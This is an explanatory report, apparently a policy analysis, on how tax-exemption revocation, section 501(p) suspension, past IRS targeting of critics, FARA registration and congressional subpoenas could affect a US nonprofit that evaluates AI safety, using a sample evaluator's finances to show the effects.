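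Under section 501(p), neither the group nor anyone else may challenge the designation, the suspension or the loss of deductions in a proceeding about federal tax, so the group could not take these arguments to the Appeals Office or bring a section 7428 suit. The wording covers only tax proceedings, although Tenenbaum told the *Chronicle* that there is no right to go to court at all. ICNL says that a group can challenge the underlying designation in federal court, and that its exemption returns automatically if it wins. It can then reclaim any tax it overpaid, with interest.

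A win in court may come too late to save a charity. The Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while considering whether to designate it a supporter of terrorism. In 2009 a federal judge ruled that the Treasury had violated the charity's rights by acting without a warrant and without giving it a meaningful chance to respond. The Treasury later agreed to release the money, and KindHearts agreed to dissolve. Suspension under section 501(p) doesn't by itself freeze a group's assets, so an evaluator could still draw on its reserve while it sued.

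In November 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had spent months on an executive order that would designate some nonprofits as having terrorist ties. According to the Jerusalem Post's account of that report, *Donald Trump weighs executive order targeting nonprofits over alleged terrorist ties*, the *Journal*'s sources said that Trump might never sign the order, and it was unclear which groups it would name. In April the White House had denied that anyone was drafting such an order. Lee (2026), in *Draconian Trump Executive Order Could Strip Art Orgs of Nonprofit Status*, identified the "any federal law" provision as the one under review. By early December there had been no report of Trump signing the order, and the coverage does not connect it to AI evaluators.

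In 2024 Congress also considered H.R. 9495, a House bill that would have let the Treasury secretary suspend the tax exemption of "terrorist supporting organizations". The House Ways and Means Committee's *House Report 118-729* (2024) shows that the bill would also have given tax relief to Americans held hostage abroad, which made it awkward to oppose. The House passed it that November, but the Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2025. A House draft dated December 2025 revives the proposed suspension power.

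Critics feared that the Treasury would use the power against groups whose politics it disliked. H.R. 6408, the earlier bill on which H.R. 9495 drew, contained safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Treasury would have had to allege material support for a terrorist organisation within the past three years, give the group 90 days to contest the claim or try to recover the money, and accept review by a federal court. The current Section 501(p) requires no notice period. If the courts upheld the reported order, charities would have less protection under it than under the bill that the Senate did not pass.

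### What the sample evaluator would lose

A charity that loses its exemption remains a nonprofit corporation, but it files the same tax return as a business and pays tax on its net income. Revocation alone doesn't allow the IRS to close the group or seize its assets. The group can change whatever the IRS objected to and reapply, or transfer its assets to another charity.

Suppose the sample evaluator spends $2 million less than it raises one year. If the whole surplus counts as taxable income, the federal tax at 21% is $420,000, about 1% of its budget. It would probably owe less, because companies don't pay income tax on genuine gifts, and in *Branch Ministries* the court noted that losing an exemption doesn't turn donations into taxable income. On that view, the IRS could tax little except the profit on the evaluator's foreign contract. Foundation grants are more likely to be taxed than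 individuals' gifts, because a grant in return for specified work can look like a payment for services.

The tax could become serious if a large grant counted as income and arrived early. Suppose the main foundation paid three years of support, $72 million, at the start of the first year. The evaluator would have spent $24 million of it by December and would owe about $10 million in tax on the remaining $48 million. It could deduct its losses from the following years only from later income, so it might wait a long time to benefit from them.

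Individual donors would lose their deductions. A donor in the top tax bracket now saves up to 35 cents on each dollar given to charity. If all the evaluator's individual donors now save the full 35 cents, and each kept the after-tax cost of giving the same, their $8 million in gifts would fall to $5.2 million. Donors who had used up their $15 million lifetime allowance might also owe gift tax of up to 40%.

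Revocation would hurt gifts of shares most, and the expected increase in AI safety donations depends on people who own stock in AI companies. An early employee who gives a tax-exempt evaluator $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing can usually deduct the full value, and nobody pays tax on the gain. After revocation, the employee would get no deduction, and the evaluator would owe about $210,000 in tax when it sold the shares.

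Foundations provide $28 million of the evaluator's $40 million. They could still support it after an ordinary revocation, but they would have to exercise what the tax code calls "expenditure responsibility". A foundation must vet the evaluator beforehand, get a written agreement that limits the money to charitable purposes, collect reports on how the money is spent, and report on the grant to the IRS. A foundation that fails to do this owes a tax of 20% of the grant, or $4.8 million on a grant of $24 million. Large foundations already do this for some of their grants, so the evaluator's main funder could probably manage, but smaller foundations might not have the staff.

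If all the smaller foundations stopped giving and individual gifts fell as described above, the evaluator would lose $6.8 million a year, or 17% of its income, and its $20 million reserve would cover the gap for almost three years. If the main foundation stopped giving too, the loss would be $30.8 million a year, and the reserve would last less than eight months. Suspension under section 501(p) would probably cause the larger loss. ICNL warns that some foundations may be unable or unwilling to fund a suspended group, and few trustees would want to explain a grant to an organisation the president had called a supporter of terrorism.

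Revocation could also affect the 20 staff on visas. Nonprofit research organisations can sponsor skilled workers for H-1B visas outside the annual lottery, but they generally need tax-exempt status to qualify. Without it, the evaluator would have to enter the lottery for new hires from abroad, and perhaps for some existing staff when their visas came up for renewal.

Officials might do more damage by pursuing the evaluator's main foundation funder instead. According to ICNL, if the IRS terminates a private foundation's status, the foundation may owe the lesser of its net assets and the total tax benefit it has ever received from its exemption.

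## How governments have used tax authorities against critics

American presidents of both parties have pressed the IRS to scrutinise their critics since at least 1961, and the targets have included research organisations as well as campaign groups. Few lost their tax exemptions. Most of the harm came from long audits, stalled applications and secret files. Congress passed two laws to prevent this. One keeps tax records confidential, and the other forbids certain senior officials from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. Since 2025 the Trump administration has given the IRS orders about broad categories of organisation, and the second law doesn't clearly cover such orders.

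### Kennedy's project and Nixon's files

The IRS's Ideological Organizations Project began with a hint from President Kennedy. When a reporter asked him in November 1961 about wealthy people's gifts to right-wing groups, he said the government shouldn't interfere with anyone's opinions, but added that he was sure the IRS checked whether untaxed money was going to the wrong purposes. An aide to the IRS commissioner then discussed possible targets with the office of Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother. The first groups named were almost all right-wing. The IRS added some left-wing ones, partly to avoid being accused of singling out the right.

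The project covered a few dozen organisations, and only a handful lost their exemptions. One was the ministry of Billy James Hargis, an anti-communist preacher. A federal appeals court upheld that revocation in 1972 because the ministry had lobbied and taken sides in elections. So a group that officials picked for its politics can still lose in court if it has broken the rules. No court or inspector stopped the project, which gradually ended during the 1960s. The public learned how it had worked from the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses that reported in 1976.

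In 1969, President Nixon's aides told the IRS commissioner that the president wanted action on activist groups, and the IRS set up a unit that became known as the Special Services Staff. The unit opened files on 8,585 people and 2,873 organisations. The FBI and the Justice Department supplied most of the names, and the unit didn't need any sign of tax evasion to open a file. Only a small share of the files led to audits. A new commissioner, Donald Alexander, closed the unit in August 1973, during the Watergate scandal.

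Nixon's staff also looked for ways to use tax law against the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation. In 1973 the IRS refused an exemption to the Center on Corporate Responsibility, which studied and criticised the conduct of large companies, much as AI watchdogs do now. When the government failed to produce White House documents, a federal judge inferred political interference and ordered the IRS to grant the exemption.

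Nixon's White House staff complained in an internal paper that IRS officials resisted them, and some did. In 1972 Nixon's lawyer John Dean gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of people who worked for or supported Nixon's election opponent. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, locked the list in a safe and did nothing with it. He had no statute to cite when he refused, and a more compliant commissioner could have ordered audits of the people on the list.

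### The two laws that followed

Before 1976, a president could open tax returns to other agencies largely by executive order. Section 6103 of the tax code, which dates from that year, makes returns confidential, along with almost everything else the IRS knows about a taxpayer, including whether it is auditing them. Treasury staff can look at this material only if they need it for tax administration. In an ordinary criminal case, investigators at other agencies generally need a court order to see what a taxpayer filed, although there are separate exceptions for terrorism. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, received a five-year prison sentence in 2024 for violating the section by leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people.

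Congress added section 7217 in 1998, after hearings on IRS abuses and at a time when many conservatives believed the Clinton administration had sent auditors after them. The staff of Congress's joint tax committee later found no credible evidence that it had. The text, in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, bars certain officials from asking the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or end an audit or other investigation of "any particular taxpayer". An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax. Officials who wilfully make the request and employees who fail to report it face up to five years in prison. Today the law would make it a crime for Dean to hand over his list and for Walters to keep it in his safe without reporting it.

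### The Tea Party applications

The next big dispute began in 2010, when IRS staff in Cincinnati started pulling out applications for tax exemption from groups with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names, which suggested conservative politics. Most of these groups wanted "social welfare" status, which allows more political activity than charity status but doesn't let donors deduct their gifts. Staff were supposed to check whether applicants planned too much campaigning, and they used the names as a shortcut. Investigators never found that the president had asked for the scrutiny.

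The inspector general's May 2013 report covered 296 applications that the IRS had set aside as potentially political. About a third of the groups had one of the three conservative terms in their names. By December 2012 the IRS had approved 108 of the applications and rejected none. Applicants had withdrawn 28, and 160 were still open, some after more than three years. Staff had also sent applicants long lists of unnecessary questions and asked some to name their donors.

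In a second report, in 2017, the inspector general found that staff had also picked out applicants with terms associated with the left, including "Progressive", "Occupy" and the successors of ACORN, a network of community organisers. The first report had focused on the complaint that Congress was asking about, whereas the second covered other criteria going back to 2004 and doesn't refute the earlier finding. Together, the reports suggest that the IRS sorted applicants by political labels from both sides, which was improper but makes a partisan plot less likely. The Justice Department had reached a similar view in 2015, when it closed its investigation without charges after finding a great deal of mismanagement and no evidence of criminal intent.

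Publicity ended the practice. The IRS apologised and dropped the criteria, its acting commissioner resigned, and in 2017 the government settled with the groups, paying $3.5 million in one class action. For AI evaluators, the delays are the most relevant part of this episode, because a new evaluator could run out of money during the 270 days it must wait before it can sue.

### From Harvard to criminal investigations

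In the spring of 2025 Trump wrote on social media that Harvard University should perhaps lose its tax exemption because of the politics it was promoting. He also objected to its diversity programmes and said it had done too little about antisemitism, according to a September 2026 letter from Democratic senators (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Trump named one taxpayer and gave its views as the reason, which came closer to what section 7217 forbids than anything a president had done in public in decades. A prosecutor would have to prove that the post was an indirect request to the IRS rather than just a complaint. There is no public report that the IRS has revoked Harvard's exemption.

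That September, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-7, which the White House published as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). It orders the IRS commissioner to ensure that no tax-exempt group is "directly or indirectly" financing political violence or domestic terrorism, and to refer offending groups, and their officers and employees, to the Justice Department. It also directs terrorism investigators to look into the institutions and individuals that fund groups responsible for violence. NSPM-7 lists "anti-capitalism", "anti-Christianity" and extremism on migration, race and gender as common threads behind the violence. It does not name any charity or revoke any exemption, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Presidential Memorandum on Countering Domestic Terrorism* (2025) notes.

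In a Department of Justice memo of 4 December 2025, *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7*, Attorney General Pam Bondi asked prosecutors to consider tax crimes where they suspect that extremist groups have defrauded the IRS. She also ordered the FBI to compile a list of groups whose acts "may constitute domestic terrorism" and to set up cash rewards for information that leads to the arrest of their leaders.

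The government faces a real problem. A Texas jury convicted nine people over an armed attack on an immigration detention centre, and if a charity paid for something like that, the IRS ought to investigate. A footnote in Bondi's memo bars investigations based solely on activities the First Amendment protects. But the main text describes the threat partly by its opinions, and an agent could easily use those as a starting point. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, compares this with the IRS's use of "Tea Party" as a search term. Thomas Brzozowski, formerly the Justice Department's counsel for domestic terrorism, argues in *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules* (2025) that the memo hollows out the limits on political investigations that followed the Church Committee.

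The IRS's criminal investigators then joined the effort. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that they were working with the FBI to investigate people and organisations that might be funding domestic terrorism or political violence. CBS News' *FBI and IRS to investigate nonprofit groups for domestic terrorism links* also cites a source who described a "command center" at the FBI, with IRS agents on one-year assignments.

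In August 2026 the *New York Post* reported that people close to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drafting a plan that could strip several left-leaning nonprofits of their tax exemptions. *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center* (Franey, 2026) named the Open Society Foundations (founded by the financier George Soros), the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. According to letters from members of Congress, the *Post* also quoted officials who wanted to finish much of the work before the November elections, and one who complained that some people at the IRS were "moving too slowly". That complaint resembles those of Nixon's staff and suggests that ordinary procedure was still slowing the effort.

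The *Post* calculated that the three organisations would have owed about $165 million for 2024 if they had paid corporate income tax. Soros's network accounts for $163.6 million of that, while the Southern Poverty Law Center would have owed $354,000. Presumably the difference comes mostly from investment income. A foundation that funds AI safety work from a large endowment would therefore face a tax risk similar to that of Soros's network, while an evaluator that spends what it raises would owe much less.

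The latest episode became public on 17 November 2026, when the *New York Times* reported on an internal IRS memo. According to Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026), the memo shows that the agency has begun at least four criminal investigations as part of the crackdown that followed Kirk's death. The pages the *Times* saw don't identify the subjects, and nobody outside the government seems to know whether the investigations are still open. So there is no way to tell yet whether they are based on evidence of tax crimes.

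The memo is more specific about protests outside Delaney Hall, an immigration jail in Newark, New Jersey. Walker (2026) reports in *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* that IRS officials looked at protesters' financial information, including payments made through the app Venmo. They also reviewed organisations that the administration believed were paying for the demonstrations. An AI evaluator that takes no part in protests could be drawn into a similar review through its donors. Suppose the foundation that gives it the most money also funds a group that organises demonstrations outside data centres, and one demonstration turns violent. Investigators looking into the foundation would find that the evaluator receives one of its largest grants.

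### How the safeguards have held up since 2025

Section 7217 doesn't apply to Congress. In September 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee urged the IRS to strip the Middle East Children's Alliance of its tax exemption over alleged ties to a Palestinian terrorist organisation, as Mizell (2026) reported in *House Republicans press IRS to strip Middle East Children's Alliance*. The same request from the White House would probably be a crime under the section.

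| Who asks the IRS to act | Does section 7217 forbid it? | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| President, vice president and their staffs | Yes, if they ask about a particular taxpayer | Trump's post about Harvard, if it was a request |
| Treasury secretary | Yes, except for a written request that follows from a change in tax policy | The plan reported in August 2026, if Bessent asked for particular audits |
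| The Treasury secretary's aides | Only if they are passing on a covered official's request | The same plan, if the aides acted alone |
| Attorney general | No | The December 2025 memo on tax crimes |
| Members of Congress | No | The request about the Middle East Children's Alliance |

The words "any particular taxpayer" leave an even larger gap. NSPM-7 orders the IRS to act against tax-exempt groups that finance violence, without naming them. The president can describe a category, and IRS staff can work out whom he has in mind. Bloomberg Government's *Strong Policies Shield Tax-Exempts From 'Domestic Terror' Probes* mentions that Bessent was also serving as IRS commissioner in the autumn of 2025. For a while, the same person could make a request and run the agency that decided on it, although Section 7217 is written as if those roles were separate.

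Enforcement depends on the Justice Department, which answers to the president, and no one appears ever to have been prosecuted under section 7217. In May 2026, the department showed how the section's exemption for attorneys general might be used. Trump had sued the IRS for $10 billion over the leak of his tax returns. An addendum to the settlement bars the agency from pursuing pending matters against him, according to Law360's *Trump et al v. Internal Revenue Service et al* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, argues that section 7217 forbids a president from having his own audit ended, even indirectly. The government could answer that the department granted the relief and that the section doesn't cover the attorney general. Two federal courts were examining the settlement in June, according to JURIST's *Federal courts consider challenges to Trump-IRS settlement as DOJ abandons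 anti-weaponization fund* (2026).

Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, testified to the Senate Finance Committee in 2026 that the agency had "never" acted on the president's remarks about his political opponents, and that the remarks had "no influence". He also promised the House Ways and Means Committee that he was "100 percent" committed to an IRS that doesn't choose its targets politically. When two House Democrats wrote to him again in September, he had not answered any of the sixteen questions they sent in April, according to the letter from Rep. Lloyd Doggett's office (2026).

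Bisignano's testimony and the November memo could both be accurate, because he was talking about the president's remarks, and the criminal investigations followed a written presidential order. His assurance is of little use to a charity, since agencies are supposed to act on written orders. It would have been much more useful if he had said how the IRS decides that a group has "indirectly" financed violence, as the senators asked in their September letter.

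Section 6103 has had mixed results. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*, the suit began over access to tax data by DOGE, the White House's cost-cutting team. In November 2025, a judge in the case ruled that the IRS had unlawfully given taxpayers' addresses to immigration authorities. The ruling shows that the section can still be enforced, but it came after the IRS had handed over the data. The terrorism exceptions may matter more to nonprofits, because they let the IRS share some information with the FBI without a court order. An official can therefore get a charity's tax information more easily by calling an inquiry into its funding a terrorism case.

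The IRS has also used section 6103 to keep its dealings with the White House secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of presidential power, has filed three lawsuits for records. The *Post* described its litigation as an accusation that the administration was illegally weaponising the tax code, but the suits ask only for documents:

- The first, from November 2025, seeks any lists of nonprofits that the government plans to investigate. Protect Democracy (2026) later added the FBI and the Justice Department as defendants.
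- The second, from April 2026, seeks records of any taxpayers whom the White House suggested for audit. The IRS refused even to search, on the ground that section 6103 would make all such records confidential, according to American Oversight's *Lawsuit Seeks Records on White House's Potential IRS Weaponization* (2026).
- The third, from a week later, seeks the IRS's instructions for carrying out NSPM-7. The agency had replied in January that it had searched and found none.

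No ruling is known in any of the three cases. In the third, the docket up to late September contains little besides the status reports the judge requires every 60 days, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Protect Democracy Project v. Internal Revenue Service*. The January reply seems inconsistent with the command center and the November memo, but it could still be true, since the IRS may have written its instructions later or passed them on through the FBI. After a year of litigation, charities have learned almost nothing about whether they are on a list.

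The slow, formal process for revoking an exemption seems to have protected groups better than either statute. By early December 2026 there was no public report that Harvard or any of the three organisations in the *Post*'s article had lost its exemption. A criminal investigation bypasses most of that process because it needs no audit or 30-day letter, and the group may not hear of it for a long time. A grand jury has already indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center in a different kind of criminal case, over claims that it funnelled donations to extremist groups. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish* reports that critics call the charge politically motivated.

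Republicans have similar complaints about the last administration. The Justice Department has published a 200-page report on what it says was the targeting of religious nonprofits under President Biden, and Judicial Watch, a conservative group, has sued for records on whether the IRS singled out January 6 protesters and nonprofits connected with them. So both parties have some reason to want better rules. In September 2026, two House Democrats introduced the PROOF Act, which would write protections for nonprofits under audit into law, according to Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026). But in January every Republican on the Ways and Means Committee had asked the IRS to oversee nonprofits more actively, including by revoking exemptions.

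### Canada and Germany

Canada openly funded a similar campaign. In January 2012 the natural resources minister, Joe Oliver, accused "environmental and other radical groups" in a public letter of trying to block oil pipelines and other projects. The government's budget that spring gave the Canada Revenue Agency extra money to audit charities' political activities. The programme eventually cost about C$13 million and was meant to cover 60 charities. Auditors started with environmental groups, then moved on to charities concerned with poverty, human rights and foreign aid. The agency said its own staff chose the targets, but ministers had made their views clear, and an advocacy group that supported the oil industry had filed complaints against several of the environmental charities.

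At the time, a Canadian charity could spend about 10% of its resources on non-partisan political activity. Under that rule, the sample evaluator could have spent $4 million a year, four times its US lobbying limit. But the Canadian rule counted much more as political activity than the US rule counts as lobbying, including public statements that a law or government policy should change. Canada Without Poverty, a small charity, believed that better laws were the way to relieve poverty, so auditors decided that it was spending almost everything on political activity.

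A newly elected government began winding the programme down in 2016, after the audits completed by then had found that charities were mostly following the rules. It suspended the remaining audits in 2017. In July 2018 an Ontario court struck down the limit because it violated Canada Without Poverty's freedom of expression, which made it hard for a later government to restart the audits on the same basis. Parliament removed the limit later that year, and charities can now spend as much as they like on non-partisan policy work that serves their charitable purpose.

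In Germany, the most important decision against a critic came from a court. The Frankfurt tax office revoked the charitable status of Attac, a network that campaigns against the power of financial markets, in 2014 because it considered the group too political. Attac won its first appeal, but the federal finance ministry backed the tax office when the case went to the Federal Fiscal Court. In January 2019, that court ruled that a charity's efforts to shape public opinion on questions such as a financial transaction tax don't count as "political education", which must be open-minded and can't mainly serve to win support for the charity's own demands. Campact, a large online campaigning organisation, lost its charitable status later that year.

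A German charity can still engage in politics to pursue a purpose listed in the tax code. In 2017 the same court let an environmental charity support a referendum on public ownership of Hamburg's energy networks, because environmental protection is on the list. Attac's broader economic aims fell outside it. The judges' independence did not protect Attac's finances. A neutral court that reads charity law narrowly can do as much damage as a hostile minister, and its ruling stays in force after the government changes.

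### Research groups and campaign groups

Scientific research is also on the German list, so an evaluator in Germany would have a much better case than Attac had. It could publish its tests and explain what they imply for a draft law, as long as it didn't spend most of its effort campaigning for the law.

American rules also favour research, but in a different way. In 1980, in a case about the feminist newspaper *Big Mama Rag*, a federal appeals court struck down the IRS's test for whether an advocacy group is educational. The court found the test so vague that officials were free to judge the group's views. The IRS now says it looks at a group's method, asking whether the group supports its claims with facts, distorts those facts or relies on inflammatory language. An evaluator that publishes its methods and its failed tests should pass easily, while a watchdog that mostly publishes denunciations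 might not.

None of this protects a research group from being chosen for an audit. Canadian auditors picked the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, partly because they thought its research might be biased and one-sided. Hundreds of academics protested, and the institute kept its charitable status, but it still had to undergo the audit. Researchers are easy to accuse of bias because nearly every study requires judgement about what to measure. An AI evaluator that tests only for dangers, and never reports that a model is safer than its predecessor, would be open to the same accusation.

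Campaign groups are easier to attack on legal grounds than research groups, because officials can count their lobbying spending or quote what they said about a candidate. Many evaluators do some campaigning as well as research. If the sample evaluator moved its lobbying to a separate organisation with its own accounts and staff, an official who disliked its findings would have to attack the research itself. The two organisations might still get most of their money from the same foundation, and investigators working under NSPM-7 have been told to look at funders.

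## When a US group must register or hand over records

An American evaluator must register under FARA if it does political or publicity work in the United States at the request of a foreign government, organisation or person, and no exemption applies. Foreign funding alone doesn't trigger this requirement. The sample evaluator, which has a contract with a foreign government's AI institute and briefs Congress on its results, could probably stay unregistered as long as the institute had no part in the briefings. Demands for records are harder to avoid, because officials can send them to a group with no foreign ties.

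### What makes a group a foreign agent

Congress passed FARA in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda, but the wording covers much more than that. Read literally, as the law firm Covington explains in *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026), it could require think tanks, universities and charities to register. The text, in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, comes down to four questions:

1. Is a foreign principal involved?
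2. Does the group act at that principal's order or request, or under its direction or control?
3. Does the group carry out certain activities inside the United States for the principal or in its interests?
4. Does an exemption apply?

Foreign principals include governments, political parties, organisations based abroad or formed under foreign law, and almost any individual outside the United States. The main exception is for US citizens whose permanent home is still in the country. A British foundation is therefore a foreign principal, and so is an American donor who has settled in London. The Act applies even when the foreign country is a US ally. In 2024 prosecutors charged Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA official, with acting for South Korea. They alleged that she provided access and advocacy in return for handbags, expensive meals and money for her think tank, according to the law firm Mayer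 Brown (2024). The Justice Department later deferred the prosecution, according to FARA.us, a website that follows the Act.

Lawyers argue most about the word "request". In a 1982 case about the Irish Northern Aid Committee, a federal appeals court placed a request somewhere between a command and a plea. The department considers, among other things, how specifically the principal identified the person and the task. If a foreign minister urges scientists everywhere to speak up about AI, a scientist who does so isn't the minister's agent, but if the minister's office asks one evaluator to brief one senator, the evaluator may well be, even if nobody pays for the briefing. The request can also come through an intermediary that depends on foreign money, such as an American charity that gets most of its money from a foreign government's grants.

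The activities that trigger registration include "political activities", meaning anything a group intends or expects to influence US officials, or any part of the public, on domestic or foreign policy. Testimony and newspaper articles can count as well as lobbying. The triggers also include advising on policy, handling money for the principal, representing its interests to officials, and acting as a "publicity agent", which Congress defined as anyone who publishes information "of any kind". An evaluator that published a purely technical report at a foreign institute's request could fit that definition.

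The exemption that seems to suit an evaluator best covers people who engage "only" in genuine academic or scientific work. Senator Cruz argued in his letter about GovAI that any political activity forfeits the exemption. The word "only" gives his reading some support, but the department's regulation withdraws the exemption from people who engage in political activities *for their foreign principal*. Under that wording, an evaluator that testified on its own behalf would keep the exemption.

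The commercial exemption covers private, nonpolitical work that furthers the principal's trade or commerce. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that it doesn't cover activities that "directly promote" a foreign government's public or political interests. The exemption therefore fits a contract to test a foreign company's model better than a contract with a government institute, which has no trade to further. A separate exemption covers activities that don't mainly serve a foreign interest. Lobbyists for private foreign clients can register under the less demanding Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, but lobbyists for foreign governments can't.

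### Registration and penalties

An agent must register with the Justice Department within ten days, under oath, and update the filing every six months. It must disclose its agreements with the principal, the money it has received, its directors' nationalities, its employees and a detailed account of its work for the principal. The public can read all of this. If the agent distributes material for the principal, it must label the material as such and file copies within 48 hours. An agent that testifies to Congress for the principal must also give the committee its latest registration statement.

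A registered evaluator could keep working and taking foreign money, and it wouldn't have to label reports unrelated to its foreign principal. The damage would mostly be to its reputation, because officials who disliked any of its findings could accurately call it a registered foreign agent.

Anyone who wilfully fails to register faces up to five years in prison and a fine, which the Act sets at $10,000. Labelling offences carry up to six months in prison. Officers and directors are personally responsible for making their organisation register, even after it dissolves, and the government can deport a noncitizen convicted under the Act. The department can also ask a federal court to order a group to register or to stop acting for the principal. In 2024, a federal appeals court held in *Attorney General v. Wynn* that once someone stops acting for the principal, the department can't sue to make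 them register. An evaluator facing such a suit could therefore avoid a court order to register by dropping the contract, but it would lose the income.

A separate law, section 951 of the criminal code, sets a sentence of up to ten years in prison for people who act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general. Registration under FARA counts as notice. The law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* describes the usual cases as clandestine or similar to espionage. The section exempts legal commercial transactions, which should cover an openly signed testing contract.

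### How the Justice Department has used the Act

Criminal cases used to be very rare. The department brought only seven between 1966 and 2016, according to *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*. An earlier case is closer to the position of an AI safety group. In 1951 prosecutors indicted the Peace Information Center, which campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons, and five of its officers, including its chairman, the writer W. E. B. Du Bois. The judge acquitted them because the government hadn't shown that the centre was acting for the foreign organisation named in the indictment, but the centre had already closed.

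In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) and section 951 to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She also told the Justice Department's FARA unit to focus on civil enforcement, new rules and guidance. Mondaq's *Is the Bondi Memorandum Dead?* quotes the passage containing both instructions. Bondi also disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force. The law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), describes the department as giving less weight to enforcing the Act in 2025.

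The memo gave only partial protection, because it left civil suits available and an attorney general can drop such a policy at any time. In September 2025, NSPM-7 directed agencies to investigate nongovernmental organisations with close foreign ties that were involved in FARA violations. In May 2026, a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former Republican congressman, of failing to register. Bondi has since left office, but the department does not appear to have formally withdrawn her limit.

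On 16 September 2026, the Justice Department publicly reminded citizens and noncitizens that they could be prosecuted as unregistered foreign agents. In *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, Klippenstein (2026) interpreted this as a threat to people who oppose AI and data centres, because Trump had begun posting two days earlier that China was behind the opposition. The warning doesn't name any AI group, and the timing alone is weak evidence of its purpose. Agreeing with a foreign government also doesn't make a group a foreign agent unless someone asked or directed the group to act.

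The Department of Justice is also rewriting its regulations. Its January 2025 proposal, *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations*, would keep the broad meaning of "request" and make clear that nonprofits, as well as businesses, can use the exemption for activities that don't mainly serve a foreign interest. But PolicyRisk counts four situations in which nobody could use the exemption, all involving work that a foreign government influences or mainly benefits from, or that is meant to promote its interests. An evaluator working directly for a government institute would therefore probably gain little.

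In August 2026 the department announced that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all, of" the proposals. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) says the department expects to widen exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use. The department gave no publication date, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach* describes how the department has meanwhile been narrowing some exemptions through advisory opinions, its written answers to people who ask whether they must register.

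### The sample evaluator's contract

Suppose first that the sample evaluator's $4 million came as a donation from the foreign government, with no conditions. The donor would be a foreign principal, but it would have made no request, so the evaluator could testify to Congress regularly without becoming its agent. Under FARA, a suspicion that the evaluator wanted to please a large donor wouldn't be enough to change that. In 2022 four senators asked why the Brookings Institution hadn't had to register over Qatari money for its centre in Doha. That case would also depend on what, if anything, Qatar asked Brookings to do in the United States.

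The contract is a harder case because it is a written request for particular work, which the evaluator has agreed to do for money. That largely settles the second of the four questions for that work. Running the tests and sending the institute a private report probably still isn't on FARA's list of activities. But the evaluator then briefs Congress on the results, which is a political activity if it hopes to influence policy. Whether it must register depends on whether it gives those briefings for the institute or for itself.

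| Fact | Suggests no need to register | Suggests a need to register |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the briefing | A congressional committee, or the evaluator | The institute |
| What the contract covers | Tests and a private report | Publication or "outreach" in the United States |
| Who controls the content | The evaluator | The institute, which edits or approves it |
| Who pays for the briefing | American donors | The institute |
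| What the evaluator recommends | Whatever it would have recommended anyway | A policy that the foreign government is promoting |

The first fact probably matters most, and a single email could decide it. If an official at the institute wrote that it would be "great if your team could take this to the Hill", and the team did, the evaluator would have trouble showing that the briefing was its own idea. The scientific exemption wouldn't help much, because the evaluator would then be engaging in political activity for its principal. The size of the contract matters less, since an evaluator that got only 1% of its income from the institute could still be the institute's agent for one briefing.

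If the contract covers only testing, and a committee invites the evaluator to explain what it found, the case against requiring the evaluator to register is much stronger than the case for it. The evaluator can ask the department for an advisory opinion to make sure. But it would have to describe the contract to officials who might want to use it against the evaluator, which it would be reluctant to do under a hostile government.

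### How a congressional subpoena works

A congressional committee can demand documents from almost anyone if it has a legitimate legislative purpose, such as finding out whether a law needs changing. It doesn't have to suspect a crime. In most House committees, the chair can issue a subpoena alone. If the recipient refuses, the committee can recommend a contempt charge, the full House votes on it, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Conviction carries between one month and a year in prison. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, both former Trump advisers, each served four months. The House can also sue to enforce a subpoena, but that takes longer.

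A group that receives a congressional subpoena usually can't sue to block it. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects members of Congress from such suits. The fund, which ran coffeehouses for soldiers and opposed the Vietnam War, was trying to keep a Senate subcommittee from getting its bank records. A group that wants to resist must therefore negotiate, or refuse and argue its case later as a defendant. The threat of prosecution is more serious if the same party controls the House and the Justice Department, because the department can decline to prosecute.

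The House Ways and Means Committee's inquiry into three groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, for example, began with letters and led to subpoenas. The committee wrote to The People's Forum, a New York activist centre, in September 2025, and to the news organisation BreakThrough News and the research institute Tricontinental in February 2026. All three declined to provide documents, and did so again after further letters in May. On 21 July the committee's chairman, Jason Smith, subpoenaed them and gave them until 7 August to comply.

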